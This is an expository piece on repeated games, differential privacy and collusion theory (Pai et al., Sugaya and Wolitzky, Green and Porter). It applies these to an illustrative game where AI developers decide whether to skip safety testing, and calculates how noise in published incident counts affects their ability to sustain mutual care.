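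In some games, players who correlate their actions can reach outcomes that no ordinary static equilibrium produces. Pai and colleagues leave open whether, for every stage game, suitable private signals could support every sequence of its correlated equilibria. The answer doesn't matter for the ten developers, because a developer who obeys a signal to take care receives a payoff 0.14 lower than from rushing, whatever the signal implies about the others. The only exact correlated equilibrium is therefore universal rushing, and in approximate ones the chance of care is again at most η/0.14. Private signals therefore don't let these developers avoid the collapse.

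The privacy condition must hold for all the players' signals taken together, which is stricter than requiring it of each signal separately. If a rival's breach slightly shifts nine developers' separate estimates, the nine together may be fairly informative even though each is nearly worthless as evidence. Nine developers who act on their estimates can then punish the breach more reliably than one could.

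### Why large groups tend to produce private signals

In a large group, ordinary measurement error can hide one member's conduct even if nobody adds noise on purpose.

Consider a published estimate of the share of players who took each action, which Pai and colleagues call a noisy histogram. In the developers' case the histogram amounts to the careful share. One developer among n can change that share by 1/n. If the error in the estimate is normally distributed and its size stays the same as the group grows, one developer's effect shrinks relative to the error, and ε + γ shrinks in proportion to √(log n)/n. The logarithm grows so slowly that this is roughly 1/n. For example, take an estimate of the careful share with a standard deviation of 10 percentage points, set γ to 1/n, and let δ be 0.9:

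| Number of developers | ε | γ | η |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.31 | 0.01 | 2.9 |
| 1,000 | 0.038 | 0.001 | 0.35 |
| 10,000 | 0.0043 | 0.0001 | 0.04 |

A lone developer's gain from rushing is about 0.2 in groups of this size. The theorem therefore sets no limit on cooperation among 100 or 1,000 developers, but among 10,000, each can take care with a probability of at most about 20% in any period. A survey that samples the group has a similar effect. If the publisher picks k of the n players at random and reports only what those k did, the result is differentially private with ε = 0 and γ = k/n, since players outside the sample don't affect the report.

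A market price can also serve as the signal. In a Cournot market, firms choose how much to produce, and the price depends on their total output. In Pai and colleagues' version, n firms each choose a quantity between 0 and 1, and the price is a decreasing function of average output multiplied by a random shock to demand. Firms see the price but not each other's quantities. They would all earn more if they all held output down, but each is tempted to produce more.

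In logarithms, the shock becomes normally distributed noise added to the effect of average output. Suppose the price falls by about 1% for each 0.01 rise in average output. A firm that goes from no output to full output then lowers the price by about 10% if there are ten firms, but by only 0.1% if there are a thousand. Ordinary swings in demand would hide a 0.1% change. So for any fixed δ, equilibrium output approaches that of a one-off market as the number of firms grows, and a large cartel with no better evidence than the price cannot last.

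The 2014 preprint gives the rate for this market as √((log n)/n), with n under the root, which for a thousand firms is about 30 times as large as √(log n)/n. The preprint's own general formula and Roth's lecture notes both give the smaller rate, so the larger one is probably a misprint. The larger rate does arise in another of the preprint's examples, where each player privately receives a noisy estimate of what each of its possible actions would have earned. Together, the n private estimates reveal more than a single public figure would. In the developers' game, the privacy parameters for such estimates would shrink roughly as 1/√n.

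In all these examples, the error in the share stays fixed as the group grows. A publisher can instead add noise to reach a chosen ε. The Laplace noise described earlier, with a scale of 2 on the count of careful developers, gives ε = 0.5 whether there are ten developers or ten thousand. The published share is very accurate in the larger group, but each member has the same protection, so a larger group does not by itself lower η. The formula for η applies to groups of every size. For the handful of companies that now train frontier models, the publisher's choice of ε matters more than any limit as n grows.

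### Earlier results

Economists found versions of the collapse long before anyone defined differential privacy. Edward Green in 1980 and Hamid Sabourian in 1990 studied repeated games in which players see only an aggregate signal. They showed that play becomes approximately myopic as the group grows, meaning players choose almost as if there were no future. They assumed continuity, which means that a small change in the distribution of actions can cause only a small change in the probabilities of the signals.

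Sugaya and Wolitzky give an example of a signal without continuity, a perfectly reliable on/off alarm that sounds whenever at least one player defects. One defection changes the signal completely, so the alarm can sustain cooperation in a group of any size. If players sometimes defect by accident, the alarm can no longer sustain cooperation in a large group, because somebody will nearly always have set it off already.

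Nabil Al-Najjar and Rann Smorodinsky reached a related conclusion in 2001 by assuming that chance affects each player's action separately. Under this assumption, only a few players can be pivotal, meaning that their own actions significantly affect what the group sees, and only those players have reason to consider future periods.

*An Antifolk Theorem for Large Repeated Games* (2017), the journal version of the collapse result, includes Green's and Sabourian's findings as special cases. Its main addition is the formula for η, which can be calculated for a particular group, discount factor and signal. The older theorems describe what happens in the limit as groups become very large.

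### What the theorem assumes

The large-group examples hold δ fixed as n grows. If ε stays fixed and δ approaches 1 instead, δ/(1 − δ) grows without limit and η soon stops constraining play. The collapse result therefore does not contradict the folk theorem of Fudenberg, Levine and Maskin, in which the signal is fixed and players may be as patient as necessary. Roth defends holding δ fixed because patience can be seen as an individual trait, which need not change as the population grows.

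Players' payoffs must also depend only on their own action and the signal, and the signal must include everything they observe about each other. These two assumptions are the hardest to meet for companies that compete in the same market. A developer that skips tests may release its model sooner and take customers from a rival, and the rival will notice its sales falling. Suppose the published figure has ε = 0.1, while some pattern of sales is three times as probable when a particular developer has rushed. The sales data then have an ε of at least ln 3, or about 1.1, and the composition rule gives a bound of at least 1.2 for the two sources together. Nearly all of that comes from sales, so adding more noise to the published figure would hardly change it.

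A leak can make cooperation sustainable again. Suppose that journalists expose a rushing developer 5% of the time and never accuse a careful one, and that every developer reads the story. Even if the official figure reveals nothing, the signal now has a γ of at least 0.05. At δ = 0.9, η is at least 0.45, so the theorem no longer rules out care. The developers could sustain universal care by agreeing to rush for ever after the first exposure. A developer that broke the agreement by rushing first would gain 0.14 but run a 5% risk of losing 0.4 in every later period. The present value of the expected loss is 0.05 × 0.4 × 9 = 0.18, which exceeds the gain and so deters the breach.

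Public incidents are less decisive evidence of rushing because careful developers have them too. If a careful developer has a visible incident in 2% of periods and a rushing one in 10%, rushing makes an incident five times as likely. But in a group of ten careful developers, at least one will have an incident in about 18% of periods. If the group gave up on care after every incident, its agreement would soon end even though nobody had rushed.

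Frontier developers can also read the system cards and incident accounts that their rivals publish under their own names. The collapse result therefore applies to them only if every other source they watch is about as private as the official total.

Pai and colleagues chose differential privacy partly because its guarantee holds up well when there are many sources. Their proof would also work with a simpler measure, the largest change that one player can make in the probability of any event. But that measure's guarantee weakens in proportion to the number of signals, whereas with many signals ε can grow roughly with the square root of their number if γ is allowed to be slightly larger. Many weak sources may therefore preserve more privacy than simple addition suggests, though a single revealing source still destroys it.

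### A tighter limit on average conduct

The collapse result considers one period at a time and allows the whole of the future to depend on that period's figure. A group cannot use the same future as a full-strength threat in every period. Sugaya and Wolitzky (2023), in *Monitoring versus Discounting in Repeated Games*, take account of this and obtain a limit that grows with the square root of δ/(1 − δ). In any Nash equilibrium, and for any player and any way of deviating,

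average gain from deviating ≤ √( δ/(1 − δ) × χ² × payoff variance ).

The average covers all periods, with later ones discounted. The payoff variance measures how much the player's payoff varies over the course of play. The chi-squared divergence, χ², measures how easy the deviation is to detect. It is the average of the squared proportional changes that the deviation causes in the signal probabilities, weighted by each signal's probability without the deviation.

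Differential privacy with γ = 0 caps χ². Let r be the ratio P′/P for a given signal, where P and P′ are its probabilities without and with the deviation. Privacy keeps r between e^(−ε) and e^ε. The average of r under P is exactly 1, because the probabilities P′ add up to 1, and χ² is the variance of r. A quantity confined to an interval, with a known average, varies most when it takes only the two end values. Its variance is then the distance from the average to the top of the interval multiplied by the distance from the average to the bottom:

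χ² ≤ (e^ε − 1) × (1 − e^(−ε)) = (e^(ε/2) − e^(−ε/2))² = (2 sinh(ε/2))².

Here sinh x, the hyperbolic sine, is half the difference between e^x and e^(−x). If payoffs lie in a range of length 1, their standard deviation is certainly no more than 1, so

average gain from deviating ≤ √(δ/(1 − δ)) × 2 sinh(ε/2).

This follows the version in the later paper by Sugaya and Wolitzky, who use the range of payoffs in place of the standard deviation. The standard deviation of a payoff between 0 and 1 is in fact never above one half, so the limit could be halved. For small ε, 2 sinh(ε/2) is almost equal to ε: at ε = 0.5 it is 0.505. The main difference from the collapse result is therefore in the number that multiplies ε:

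| δ | Multiplier for a single period, δ/(1 − δ) | Multiplier for average play, √(δ/(1 − δ)) |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1 | 1 |
| 0.9 | 9 | 3 |
| 0.99 | 99 | 9.9 |
| 0.999 | 999 | 32 |

Patience therefore offsets privacy much less than the collapse result alone would suggest. If a small ε is halved, δ/(1 − δ) must quadruple to compensate, whereas the single-period formula would require it only to double.

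The derivation needs γ = 0 because χ² can be infinite otherwise. In the leak described above, for example, a true accusation has zero probability unless somebody rushes, so the proportional change in its probability has no limit. Normally distributed noise also requires a positive γ under the definition of differential privacy, but it avoids this problem because its χ² can be calculated directly. For the estimates of the careful share in the earlier table, with δ = 0.9, the limit on the average gain is 0.30 for 100 developers, 0.03 for 1,000 and 0.003 for 10,000. With 1,000 developers, where the single-period theorem gives no useful limit, each could therefore be careful in at most about 15% of periods on average.

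### Why the limit applies only on average

A group could make all later payoffs depend on the first quarter's figure. Everyone would be careful forever if the figure was good and rush forever if it was bad. The threat in that quarter might come close to the single-period limit, but the figure would settle the whole future, leaving nothing to deter a breach in later periods. Sugaya and Wolitzky note that their method does not improve on earlier limits for play in any one period, so the collapse result still sets the limit for a single important release.

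The proof relies on a limit to how much a player's future payoff can vary in total. To deter a breach in some period, the future payoff must vary with that period's signal, and it must vary more when the breach is harder to detect. These variations add up over time, and their total cannot exceed what the variation in the stage game's payoffs allows. Because players discount the future, the variation must also come fairly soon. Averaging the requirement over all periods gives the square root.

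The same square root appears if the group reviews a developer's record at intervals. At δ = 0.99, reviews have to come about every 100 periods, because the developer would discount a more distant one too heavily. Over 100 periods, the number of bad signals varies by chance by on the order of 10, the square root of 100, so one extra bad signal changes the outcome of the review only about one time in ten. A longer record makes the review fairer but makes each breach less likely to change the outcome.

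In the ten-developer game, the average gain from always rushing is 0.14 times the fraction of periods in which a developer is careful. If the limit on this gain is 0.07, a developer can be careful in at most half of all periods, weighted by discounting. It might be careful every other quarter, or for some years and then never again. An agreement to finish safety tests before every release has to work in nearly every period, so the average limit is more demanding for patient developers.

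Sugaya and Wolitzky also work through a prisoner's dilemma in which each player earns 1 if both cooperate and nothing if both defect, while a lone defector earns 2 and its victim loses 1. A separate signal indicates each player's action and is correct with a fixed probability. If that probability is 60%, ε is ln 1.5, or about 0.41, and χ² is 1/6, the maximum this ε allows. At δ = 0.9, their formula limits the players' average payoff to at most about 0.87. The players may not be able to reach this upper limit, but it is high enough to allow a good deal of cooperation despite very unreliable signals.

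The square-root limit holds however information is distributed among the players, whether signals are public or private, and even if a neutral mediator sees every signal and privately advises each player what to do. A mediator who receives named reports has a better signal than the noised total, and the limit would then depend on the reports.

In general, the square root is also the right order of magnitude. Sugaya and Wolitzky prove that cooperation becomes possible once every deviation is easy enough to detect relative to 1 − δ, provided that no signal is too rare and that the public sees a separate, independent signal about each player. An anonymous total doesn't provide separate signals, since it falls by the same amount whoever rushes. Developers who see only such a total might be unable to sustain as much cooperation as the square-root limit allows.

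## How much privacy noise would it take to end cooperation among ten developers?

Suppose the ten developers have a discount factor of 0.9 and learn about each other only from a published count of careful developers, with Laplace noise added. A developer gains 0.14 by rushing. If the threat of future punishment cannot offset that gain, full cooperation is impossible.

With γ = 0, the collapse result of Pai and colleagues limits the gain that punishment can offset to 9ε. That is below 0.14 only if ε is below about 0.016. The square-root limit, in the form that Sugaya and Wolitzky use in their later paper, is 3 × 2 sinh(ε/2), which is below 0.14 if ε is below about 0.047. At ε = 1 the two limits are 9 and 3.1, so neither excludes cooperation. (These calculations, and all those below for the developers' game, are illustrative and come from no published source.)

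At both thresholds, the noise is much larger than the true count, which can only run from zero to ten. The standard deviation of the Laplace noise is √2/ε, which is about 91 at ε = 0.016 and about 30 at ε = 0.047. Even at ε = 0.047, if all ten developers had been careful, the published count would exceed 40 about one time in eight.

### A sharper limit for this game

The thresholds are so low partly because the formulas allow payoffs to vary over the full range from 0 to 1, and the developers' payoffs vary much less. The original form of the square-root limit, in Sugaya and Wolitzky's 2023 paper, uses the actual variance of payoffs instead.

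Let q be the average share of developers who are careful, over all periods and with later periods discounted. For a given q, payoffs vary most when all ten developers switch together between care and rushing. Each then earns either 0.6 or 0.2, and the variance is 0.16 × q(1 − q). A developer that always rushes gains 0.14q on average. Its deviation affects the signal only in the periods when it should have been careful, so χ² is at most q × (2 sinh(ε/2))². Putting these into the formula gives

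(0.14q)² ≤ 9 × q(2 sinh(ε/2))² × 0.16q(1 − q),

and therefore, if there is any care at all,

1 − q ≥ 0.0136 / (2 sinh(ε/2))².

The same limit holds for the average of the ten developers if they behave differently from one another.

At any finite ε, the ten developers cannot all be careful in every period. If they were, payoffs would never vary, so no figure could trigger a punishment and nothing would deter rushing. But the shortfall can be small. Under the formula, developers can be careful in up to 98.7% of cases at ε = 1 and up to 94.7% at ε = 0.5.

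When ε is below about 0.117, the formula implies that developers take no care in any equilibrium. This conclusion is much stronger than the one from the 0.047 threshold, which also applies to every equilibrium. The noise needed is still large, with a standard deviation of about 12.

### The best agreement in which everyone acts alike

These limits show when cooperation is impossible. To find out when it is possible, we can look at agreements in which all ten developers always do the same thing. They are careful until a bad figure arrives, and then they all rush, either for a while or forever. *Information and Timing in Repeated Partnerships* (Abreu, Milgrom and Pearce, 1991), a study of partners who monitor each other imperfectly, provides a well-known formula for the best payoff such an agreement can reach.

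Let v be each developer's average payoff per period under the agreement. A bad figure appears with probability p when everyone is careful and with probability L × p when one developer rushes, so L is the likelihood ratio. After a bad figure, each developer's expected future payoff falls by D per period. Then

v = (1 − δ) × 0.6 + δ × (v − pD).

A developer has no reason to rush if

(1 − δ) × 0.14 ≤ δ × (Lp − p) × D.

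Punishing innocent developers is wasteful, so the best agreement uses the smallest D that satisfies this condition. The two sides are then equal, and the expected cost of false alarms, δpD, is (1 − δ) × 0.14/(L − 1). Substituting this into the first equation and dividing by 1 − δ gives

v = 0.6 − 0.14/(L − 1).

In general, the best symmetric payoff falls short of the payoff from full cooperation by the gain from rushing divided by L − 1. Any punishment must cause a large enough loss to deter a breach, and innocent developers bear a share of that loss that depends only on L. Longer or harsher punishments do not help, because the group must then use them less often to keep v the same. Once δ is high enough for the threat to work, more patience does not help either.

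Pure differential privacy, with γ = 0, caps L at e^ε. The Laplace count reaches this cap for any cut-off of 9 or lower. Each developer gains 0.6 − 0.2 = 0.4 per period from cooperation. False alarms use up this gain when 0.14/(L − 1) = 0.4, which gives L = 1.35 and ε = ln 1.35 ≈ 0.30. At or below this ε, no symmetric agreement can sustain care, however patient the developers are.

The next table compares the best symmetric agreement with the sharper limit above. The average payoff is 0.2 + 0.4q, so the share of the surplus that remains equals the average share of developers who are careful.

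| ε | Highest possible L | Surplus kept by the best symmetric agreement | δ it needs | Upper limit for any equilibrium at δ = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 1.22 | None | – | 66% |
| 0.3 | 1.35 | None | – | 85% |
| 0.5 | 1.65 | 46% | 0.79 | 95% |
| 1 | 2.72 | 80% | 0.58 | 99% |
| 2 | 7.39 | 95% | 0.46 | 99.8% |

The minimum δ comes from the limit on punishment. The group cannot leave a developer with less than 0.2, so D is at most v − 0.2.

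At ε = 1 and δ = 0.9, the developers could use a very simple agreement in which they are all careful until the published figure first falls below about 7.1, and then all rush forever. If nobody breaks the agreement, noise pushes the figure that low in 2.8% of periods, so care lasts 35 periods on average, or almost nine years of quarterly reports. At ε = 0.5, the best cut-off is about 7.3. Noise then pushes the figure below it in 13% of periods, and the agreement lasts less than two years on average.

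The value of ε also limits how much rivals can learn. Suppose a rival thinks there is an even chance that a particular developer rushed last quarter. After seeing a figure with ε = 1, the rival could raise its estimate to at most 73%. The maximum is 62% at ε = 0.5 and 57% at ε = 0.30, where symmetric cooperation ends. A figure can therefore support a good deal of cooperation while leaving substantial doubt about whether any particular developer rushed.

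### Why the shape of the noise matters

The cap on L applies only when γ is zero. With normally distributed noise, the likelihood ratio keeps rising as the cut-off moves further from the expected figure. Very patient developers could therefore rely on extremely rare and bad figures and keep nearly all of the surplus.

Normal noise would leave less patient developers much worse off than Laplace noise would. In the earlier example, the normal noise has ε = 0.5, γ = 0.01 and a standard deviation of 6.2. To get a likelihood ratio above 1.35 for each figure that counts as bad, the group could count only figures below about −2. Figures that low appear in only 2.6% of periods when everyone is careful and 3.7% when one developer rushes. This difference is too small to deter rushing unless δ is above about 0.99. At δ = 0.9, normal noise with ε = 0.5 therefore ends symmetric cooperation, whereas Laplace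 noise with the same ε leaves 46% of the surplus.

### The range that neither result settles

At δ = 0.9, no equilibrium contains any care if ε is below 0.117. A symmetric agreement starts to work at an ε of about 0.38, slightly above 0.30 because these developers are not infinitely patient. Neither result shows whether developers could cooperate at values in between. The undecided range changes with δ:

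| δ | No care is possible below this ε | A symmetric agreement works above this ε |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.35 | 1.16 |
| 0.9 | 0.12 | 0.38 |
| 0.99 | 0.035 | 0.31 |
| 0.999 | 0.011 | 0.30 |

As developers become more patient, the lower threshold approaches zero, but the upper one never falls below 0.30.

Agreements in which developers play different roles might fill part of this gap. Sugaya and Wolitzky note that strongly symmetric equilibria are typically less efficient than equilibria in general. The folk theorem of Fudenberg, Levine and Maskin implies that sufficiently patient developers could get close to full cooperation even at values of ε where symmetric agreements fail completely.

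An asymmetric agreement would reward some developers when it punishes others, but in the developers' game a reward takes more from the other developers than it gives the recipient. The group can reward a developer by excusing it from care for a period, which raises that developer's payoff by 0.14 but lowers the payoff of each of the other nine by 0.06, a total loss of 0.54. It is therefore unclear how much such an agreement could achieve at δ = 0.9.

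A large gap of this kind also appears in the two-player prisoner's dilemma in Sugaya and Wolitzky's 2023 paper. When periods are very short and signals are public, the players can average 0.9 out of a possible 1 only if the ratio of χ² to 1 − δ is at least 2, and Sugaya and Wolitzky prove that they can if it is at least about 340. Since χ² is roughly proportional to ε² when ε is small, this 170-fold gap corresponds to about a 13-fold gap in ε. The undecided range for the ten developers at δ = 0.9 is only about threefold.

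### Ten developers or a thousand

Whether a larger group makes cooperation harder depends on what stays fixed as it grows, ε or the error in the published share.

With n developers, the gain from rushing is 0.2 − 0.6/n, and the surplus from cooperation is still 0.4. If the publisher always adds Laplace noise of scale 1 to the count, ε is 1 for every n, and the gain from rushing never exceeds 0.2. A group of any size therefore keeps at least 71% of the surplus if δ is about 0.69 or more.

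Now suppose the noise has a scale of 0.1 on the published share, or 10 percentage points. One developer can change the share by only 1/n, so ε is 10/n. The two cases coincide at ten developers and then diverge:

| Number of developers | Surplus kept with ε fixed at 1 | ε with noise of 0.1 on the share | Surplus kept with that noise |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 88% | 2 | 97% |
| 10 | 80% | 1 | 80% |
| 20 | 75% | 0.5 | 35% |
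| 27 | 74% | 0.37 | 1% |
| 28 | 74% | 0.36 | None |
| 1,000 | 71% | 0.01 | None |

Symmetric cooperation ends above 27 developers in the second case, which is the one that resembles ordinary measurement error.

The favourable result with ε fixed depends on careful developers never having lapses. In a large group, such lapses would make a single breach harder to detect.

### Protecting an incident or protecting a developer

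A value of ε means little without the unit of privacy, which is the data the guarantee covers. The unit might be one incident report or everything one developer reports in a quarter.

Suppose the publisher releases the total number of incidents instead of the count of careful developers, and assume for simplicity that careful developers file no reports. If the publisher adds Laplace noise of scale 5, it can describe its guarantee as ε = 0.2 per incident. If it also counts at most five incidents from each developer, it can describe the same noise as ε = 1 per developer.

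If a developer that rushes files five reports, the likelihood ratio can be as high as e, about 2.7, and 80% of the surplus remains. If it files only one, the ratio can be at most e^0.2, about 1.22, and symmetric cooperation fails. The noise and the official guarantee are the same in both cases. An ε above 0.30 for each developer is therefore necessary for symmetric cooperation when γ is zero, but it may not be enough, because cooperation depends on how far a breach actually moves the figure compared with the noise.

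A publisher can unintentionally weaken cooperation by raising the cap on incidents per developer to allow for a very bad quarter. If the cap rises from five to 20 and ε stays at 1 per developer, the scale of the noise rises to 20. Even a breach that produces five reports then gives a likelihood ratio of at most e^0.25, or 1.28, which is too low for a symmetric agreement. Lowering the cap reduces the noise, but once a developer reaches the cap, further incidents don't affect the total.

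### Spreading a yearly limit over several reports

Developers might want a privacy guarantee that covers their conduct over a whole year. If the publisher sets a yearly limit of ε = 1 and issues four quarterly counts, basic composition allows ε = 0.25 for each. That is below the 0.30 needed to sustain cooperation, although ε = 1 would be enough if it applied to a single period.

Advanced composition sometimes allows less noise. Pai and colleagues cite a theorem by Cynthia Dwork, Guy Rothblum and Salil Vadhan for k reports that each have privacy parameter ε′. If the reports have no γ of their own, then for any chosen yearly γ above zero they jointly satisfy differential privacy with

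ε = √(2k ln(1/γ)) × ε′ + kε′(e^ε′ − 1).

For a yearly ε of 1, with γ set at 0.01 in the advanced case, the rules allow the following values of ε for each report:

| Reports per year | Basic composition | Advanced composition |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.25 | 0.15 |
| 12 | 0.083 | 0.086 |
| 52 | 0.019 | 0.042 |
| 365 | 0.0027 | 0.016 |

The basic rule is better for quarterly reports, which fits Pai and colleagues' remark that it can give the stronger result when there are few reports. The two rules are nearly equal for monthly reports, and the advanced rule is clearly better for weekly ones. With a smaller γ, the advanced rule would need even more reports to outperform the basic one. All the values in the table are below 0.30.

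Symmetric cooperation would be possible only if the yearly ε exceeded 1.2 for quarterly reports or 3.6 for monthly ones. For weekly reports, the yearly ε would have to exceed about 12 under the advanced rule or 15.6 under the basic one.

The publisher could instead release a single figure at the end of the year. Pearce and colleagues distinguish between lowering the interest rate, shortening the period for which players' actions are fixed, and reporting accumulated information sooner. All three changes have the same effect under perfect monitoring, but they can have very different effects when monitoring is noisy, and the developers can then be worse off if they get information sooner.

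Suppose the developers still choose between care and rushing every quarter, with δ = 0.9 per quarter. At the end of the year, the publisher adds the four quarterly counts of careful developers, which total 40 if everyone was careful all year. A developer that rushes all year lowers this total by four, so noise of scale 4 protects its record for the whole year at ε = 1. One quarter of rushing still produces a likelihood ratio of only e^0.25. But the group now risks a false alarm once a year instead of four times, and the same threat deters rushing in all four quarters.

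| Protection for a developer's whole year | Surplus kept with four quarterly figures | Surplus kept with one yearly figure |
|---|---|---|
| ε = 1 | None | 64% |
| ε = 4 | 80% | 94% |

At ε = 1, the group would have to respond to any total of 38 or lower by rushing, and the rushing would almost always last forever. Even when everyone has been careful, noise would produce such a total in about 30% of years, so the agreement would last a little over three years on average. The calculation already includes discounting for the delay of up to a year before the developers could respond to a breach.

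For developers who punish collectively and want yearly privacy, a yearly schedule like California's therefore has an advantage over more frequent releases.

### Values of ε in practice

In 2021, the US Census Bureau set the privacy budget for its 2020 redistricting data at ε = 17.14 for the tables on people and ε = 2.47 for the tables on housing units, with a very small γ. Both values of ε are far above the thresholds for the ten developers. If a pure guarantee of ε = 2.47 covered one developer's conduct in one quarter, the likelihood ratio could reach 11.8, and a symmetric agreement could keep 97% of the surplus. At ε = 17.14, the ratio could reach tens of millions.

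The comparison is rough. The Census figures cover many statistics released together, so any one table could be much more private than the total budget suggests. They also protect people and housing units within a population of hundreds of millions. A national total can remain useful with a lot of added noise, but noise with a standard deviation of 3 badly distorts a count that cannot exceed ten.

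NIST discourages judging a system by ε alone. Its guidance, by Near and colleagues, arranges the factors that determine whether a guarantee is meaningful in a "differential privacy pyramid" and describes common mistakes in implementing the mathematics. According to *Understanding NIST SP 800-226*, a summary by the compliance firm Captain Compliance, the pyramid includes the privacy parameters, the unit of privacy, security and how an organisation collects its data. Each layer depends on those below it. NIST adds that a lack of standards makes differential privacy harder to adopt and use effectively.

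If a clearing house that collects developers' safety reports promised "ε = 1", that would therefore not settle how much privacy developers have or whether they can sustain cooperation. The promise could apply to each incident, which might reveal a great deal about a developer with ten incidents. It could also cover everything a developer does in a year, which would rule out symmetric cooperation if the clearing house published quarterly counts.

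## Can developers cooperate if only exact totals are published?

A regulator such as California's could publish exact totals, with names removed but no noise added. Under the definition of differential privacy, such a total can give a developer no protection.

Suppose careful developers never have bad outcomes, and the regulator publishes the exact number of careful developers each quarter. If nine of the ten developers are careful, the published count is ten when the tenth is also careful and nine when it rushes. The tenth developer's choice therefore changes the probability of a count of nine from zero to one. No finite ε allows for that change, so the definition holds only with γ = 1, which any reporting rule satisfies. With γ = 1 and δ = 0.9, the collapse result sets no limit on cooperation.

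Even a single yes-or-no signal would be enough here, such as the alarm in Sugaya and Wolitzky's 2026 paper, which sounds whenever at least one player defects. In the developers' game, the gain from rushing never exceeds 0.2, whatever the size of the group, and a permanent return to rushing costs each developer 0.4 per period. A δ of one third is therefore enough to sustain universal care among ten developers or ten million. Nobody needs to know who rushed, because the punishment is collective. (The calculations for the developers' game, here and below, are illustrative and come from no published source.)

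### What lapses do to an exact total

The alarm works so well only because careful developers never set it off. Suppose instead that a careful developer has a bad outcome, or lapse, in 10% of quarters and a rushing developer has one in 90%, independently of the other developers. The regulator publishes the exact number of developers with bad outcomes. Payoffs are unchanged and already include the average loss from lapses.

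An alarm that sounds for any bad outcome would go off in 65% of quarters even if all ten developers were careful. Under the formula from Pearce and colleagues, a collective agreement based on this alarm keeps only 26% of the surplus from cooperation. With twelve developers, it keeps none of the surplus, however patient they are. With 100 careful developers, the alarm would stay silent in about one in 38,000 quarters.

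The group does better if it tolerates a few bad outcomes and responds only to a high total. The next table compares ten developers with 100, using cut-offs that careful groups exceed about equally often:

| | 10 developers | 100 developers |
|---|---|---|
| Total that counts as bad | 3 or more | 15 or more |
| Chance of a bad total if all are careful | 7% | 7% |
| Chance if one rushes | 21% | 11% |
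| Likelihood ratio | 3.0 | 1.5 |
| Gain from rushing | 0.14 | 0.194 |
| Surplus kept | 82% | 10% |
| Lowest δ at which the agreement works | 0.76 | 0.992 |

A developer that rushes adds 0.8 bad outcomes to the total on average, whatever the size of the group. The total varies by chance, with a standard deviation of about 0.9 for ten careful developers and 3 for 100, so one breach is much harder to tell from bad luck in the larger group. The 100 developers could keep about half of the surplus by responding only to totals of 20 or more, but they would need a δ of 0.998.

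With ten developers, a 10% lapse rate reduces the surplus about as much as deliberately adding noise to the count. With noise at ε = 1 and no lapses, developers kept 80% of the surplus.

These results also depend on rushing being very likely to cause a visible problem. If a developer that rushes has a bad outcome in only 50% of quarters, ten developers with δ = 0.9 can keep 64% of the surplus. At 30%, an agreement of this kind can work only if δ is at least 0.97.

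Lapses give developers some privacy about their conduct but none about their outcomes. A bad outcome is only nine times as likely for a developer that rushes as for a careful one, so the exact total satisfies differential privacy for the choice between care and rushing, with ε = ln 9 (about 2.2) in a group of any size.

### Price wars that nobody deserves

*Noncooperative Collusion under Imperfect Price Information* (Green and Porter, 1984) presents economists' standard model of a group that punishes itself in response to an ambiguous total. The group is a cartel whose members see only the market price, which also depends on random changes in demand. The firms restrict output until the price falls below an agreed trigger. Then, for a fixed time, they produce as much as they would in a one-off market, which amounts to a price war, before restricting output again.

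In equilibrium no firm ever cheats, so every firm can work out that weak demand caused the low price. The firms still have the price war, because if low prices went unpunished, each firm would gain by overproducing in normal times and the cartel would collapse.

Ten developers could copy this arrangement. At δ = 0.9, they would have just enough reason to take care if everyone rushed for four quarters after any quarter with three or more bad outcomes. If nobody ever broke the agreement, care would last about three and a half years on average, and then everyone would rush for a year.

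That year could be part of what sustains the agreement, although an outside observer might take it as proof that the agreement had failed. In Green and Porter's model, recurring price wars help keep a cartel together. Economists used to read them as evidence that a cartel was fragile and that governments had little need to intervene. Green and Porter thought the American rail freight industry of the 1880s fitted their assumptions well. In a numerical example in their appendix, with values close to Porter's estimates for that industry, a ten-week price war occurs about once a year.

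A price war at least gives customers lower prices. In a year of general rushing, every developer would skip safety work at the same time, and people outside the industry would bear some of the risk. The payoffs in the developers' game leave out that harm, so the 82% overstates the value of such an agreement to society.

Green and Porter also report that the most profitable cartel restricts output less than a monopolist would. The firms give up some profit in normal times to make price wars rarer and shorter. Developers might similarly agree on a less expensive set of safety tests. They would gain less by skipping those tests, so it would take less punishment to deter them.

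The firms in the model choose only how much to produce, and they all receive the same price for the same product. They therefore cannot punish one member alone, even if they suspect it of cheating. Developers who see only an anonymous total are in much the same position.

### Why collective punishment fails in large groups

Sugaya and Wolitzky open with a passage from the philosopher David Hume about draining a shared meadow. Hume thought two neighbours could manage it, because each sees that failing to do his part would mean "the abandoning of the whole project". He thought a thousand people could not, because each would try to leave the work to the others. Sugaya and Wolitzky's theorem on collective punishment makes this intuition precise.

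The theorem covers co-linear equilibria, in which all players' future payoffs move along a single line. Bad news for one player may be bad for all the others in fixed proportion, or the players may form two opposed groups, one of which gains whenever the other loses. In a symmetric game where everyone gains and loses equally, these equilibria are the familiar agreements that rely on price wars.

When lapses are independent, a large group cannot cooperate in a co-linear equilibrium unless 1/(1 − δ) is exponentially large relative to the number of players, n. More precisely, for any ρ > 0, if (1 − δ) × exp(n^(1−ρ)) grows without limit as n grows, average play in every co-linear equilibrium approaches static play.

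This is because the cut-off must meet two requirements. The chance that one developer's conduct pushes the total over the cut-off, multiplied by the size of the punishment, must be at least as large as the gain from rushing. The chance of a false alarm, multiplied by the same punishment, cannot exceed what the group stands to lose. The chance of one developer pushing the total over the cut-off therefore cannot be too small relative to the chance of a false alarm.

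If the cut-off is near the average, the chance that one developer tips the total past it shrinks in proportion to 1/√n as the group grows, while false alarms stay common. The group can restore the balance between the two only by moving the cut-off further into the tail, to a distance from the average that grows with √n in standard deviations. But the probability of a total that extreme falls exponentially with the square of the distance, and so exponentially with n. If one developer almost never triggers the punishment, the punishment must be very large to deter that developer, and the largest possible punishment is proportional to 1/(1 − δ).

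The developers' game already shows this pattern at moderate sizes. For each group, the table gives the cut-off that requires the least patience. If developers discount the future only because the game might end, they expect it to last 1/(1 − δ) quarters.

| Number of developers | Bad outcomes that trigger permanent rushing | Lowest δ per quarter | Expected length of the game, 1/(1 − δ) |
|---|---|---|---|
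| 10 | 2 | 0.62 | Under 1 year |
| 20 | 3 | 0.82 | 1.4 years |
| 50 | 8 | 0.95 | 5 years |
| 100 | 16 | 0.989 | 23 years |
| 200 | 32 | 0.999 | About 250 years |

Quadrupling the group from 50 to 200 doubles the cut-off's distance above the average, from 1.4 to 2.8 standard deviations, as the argument implies.

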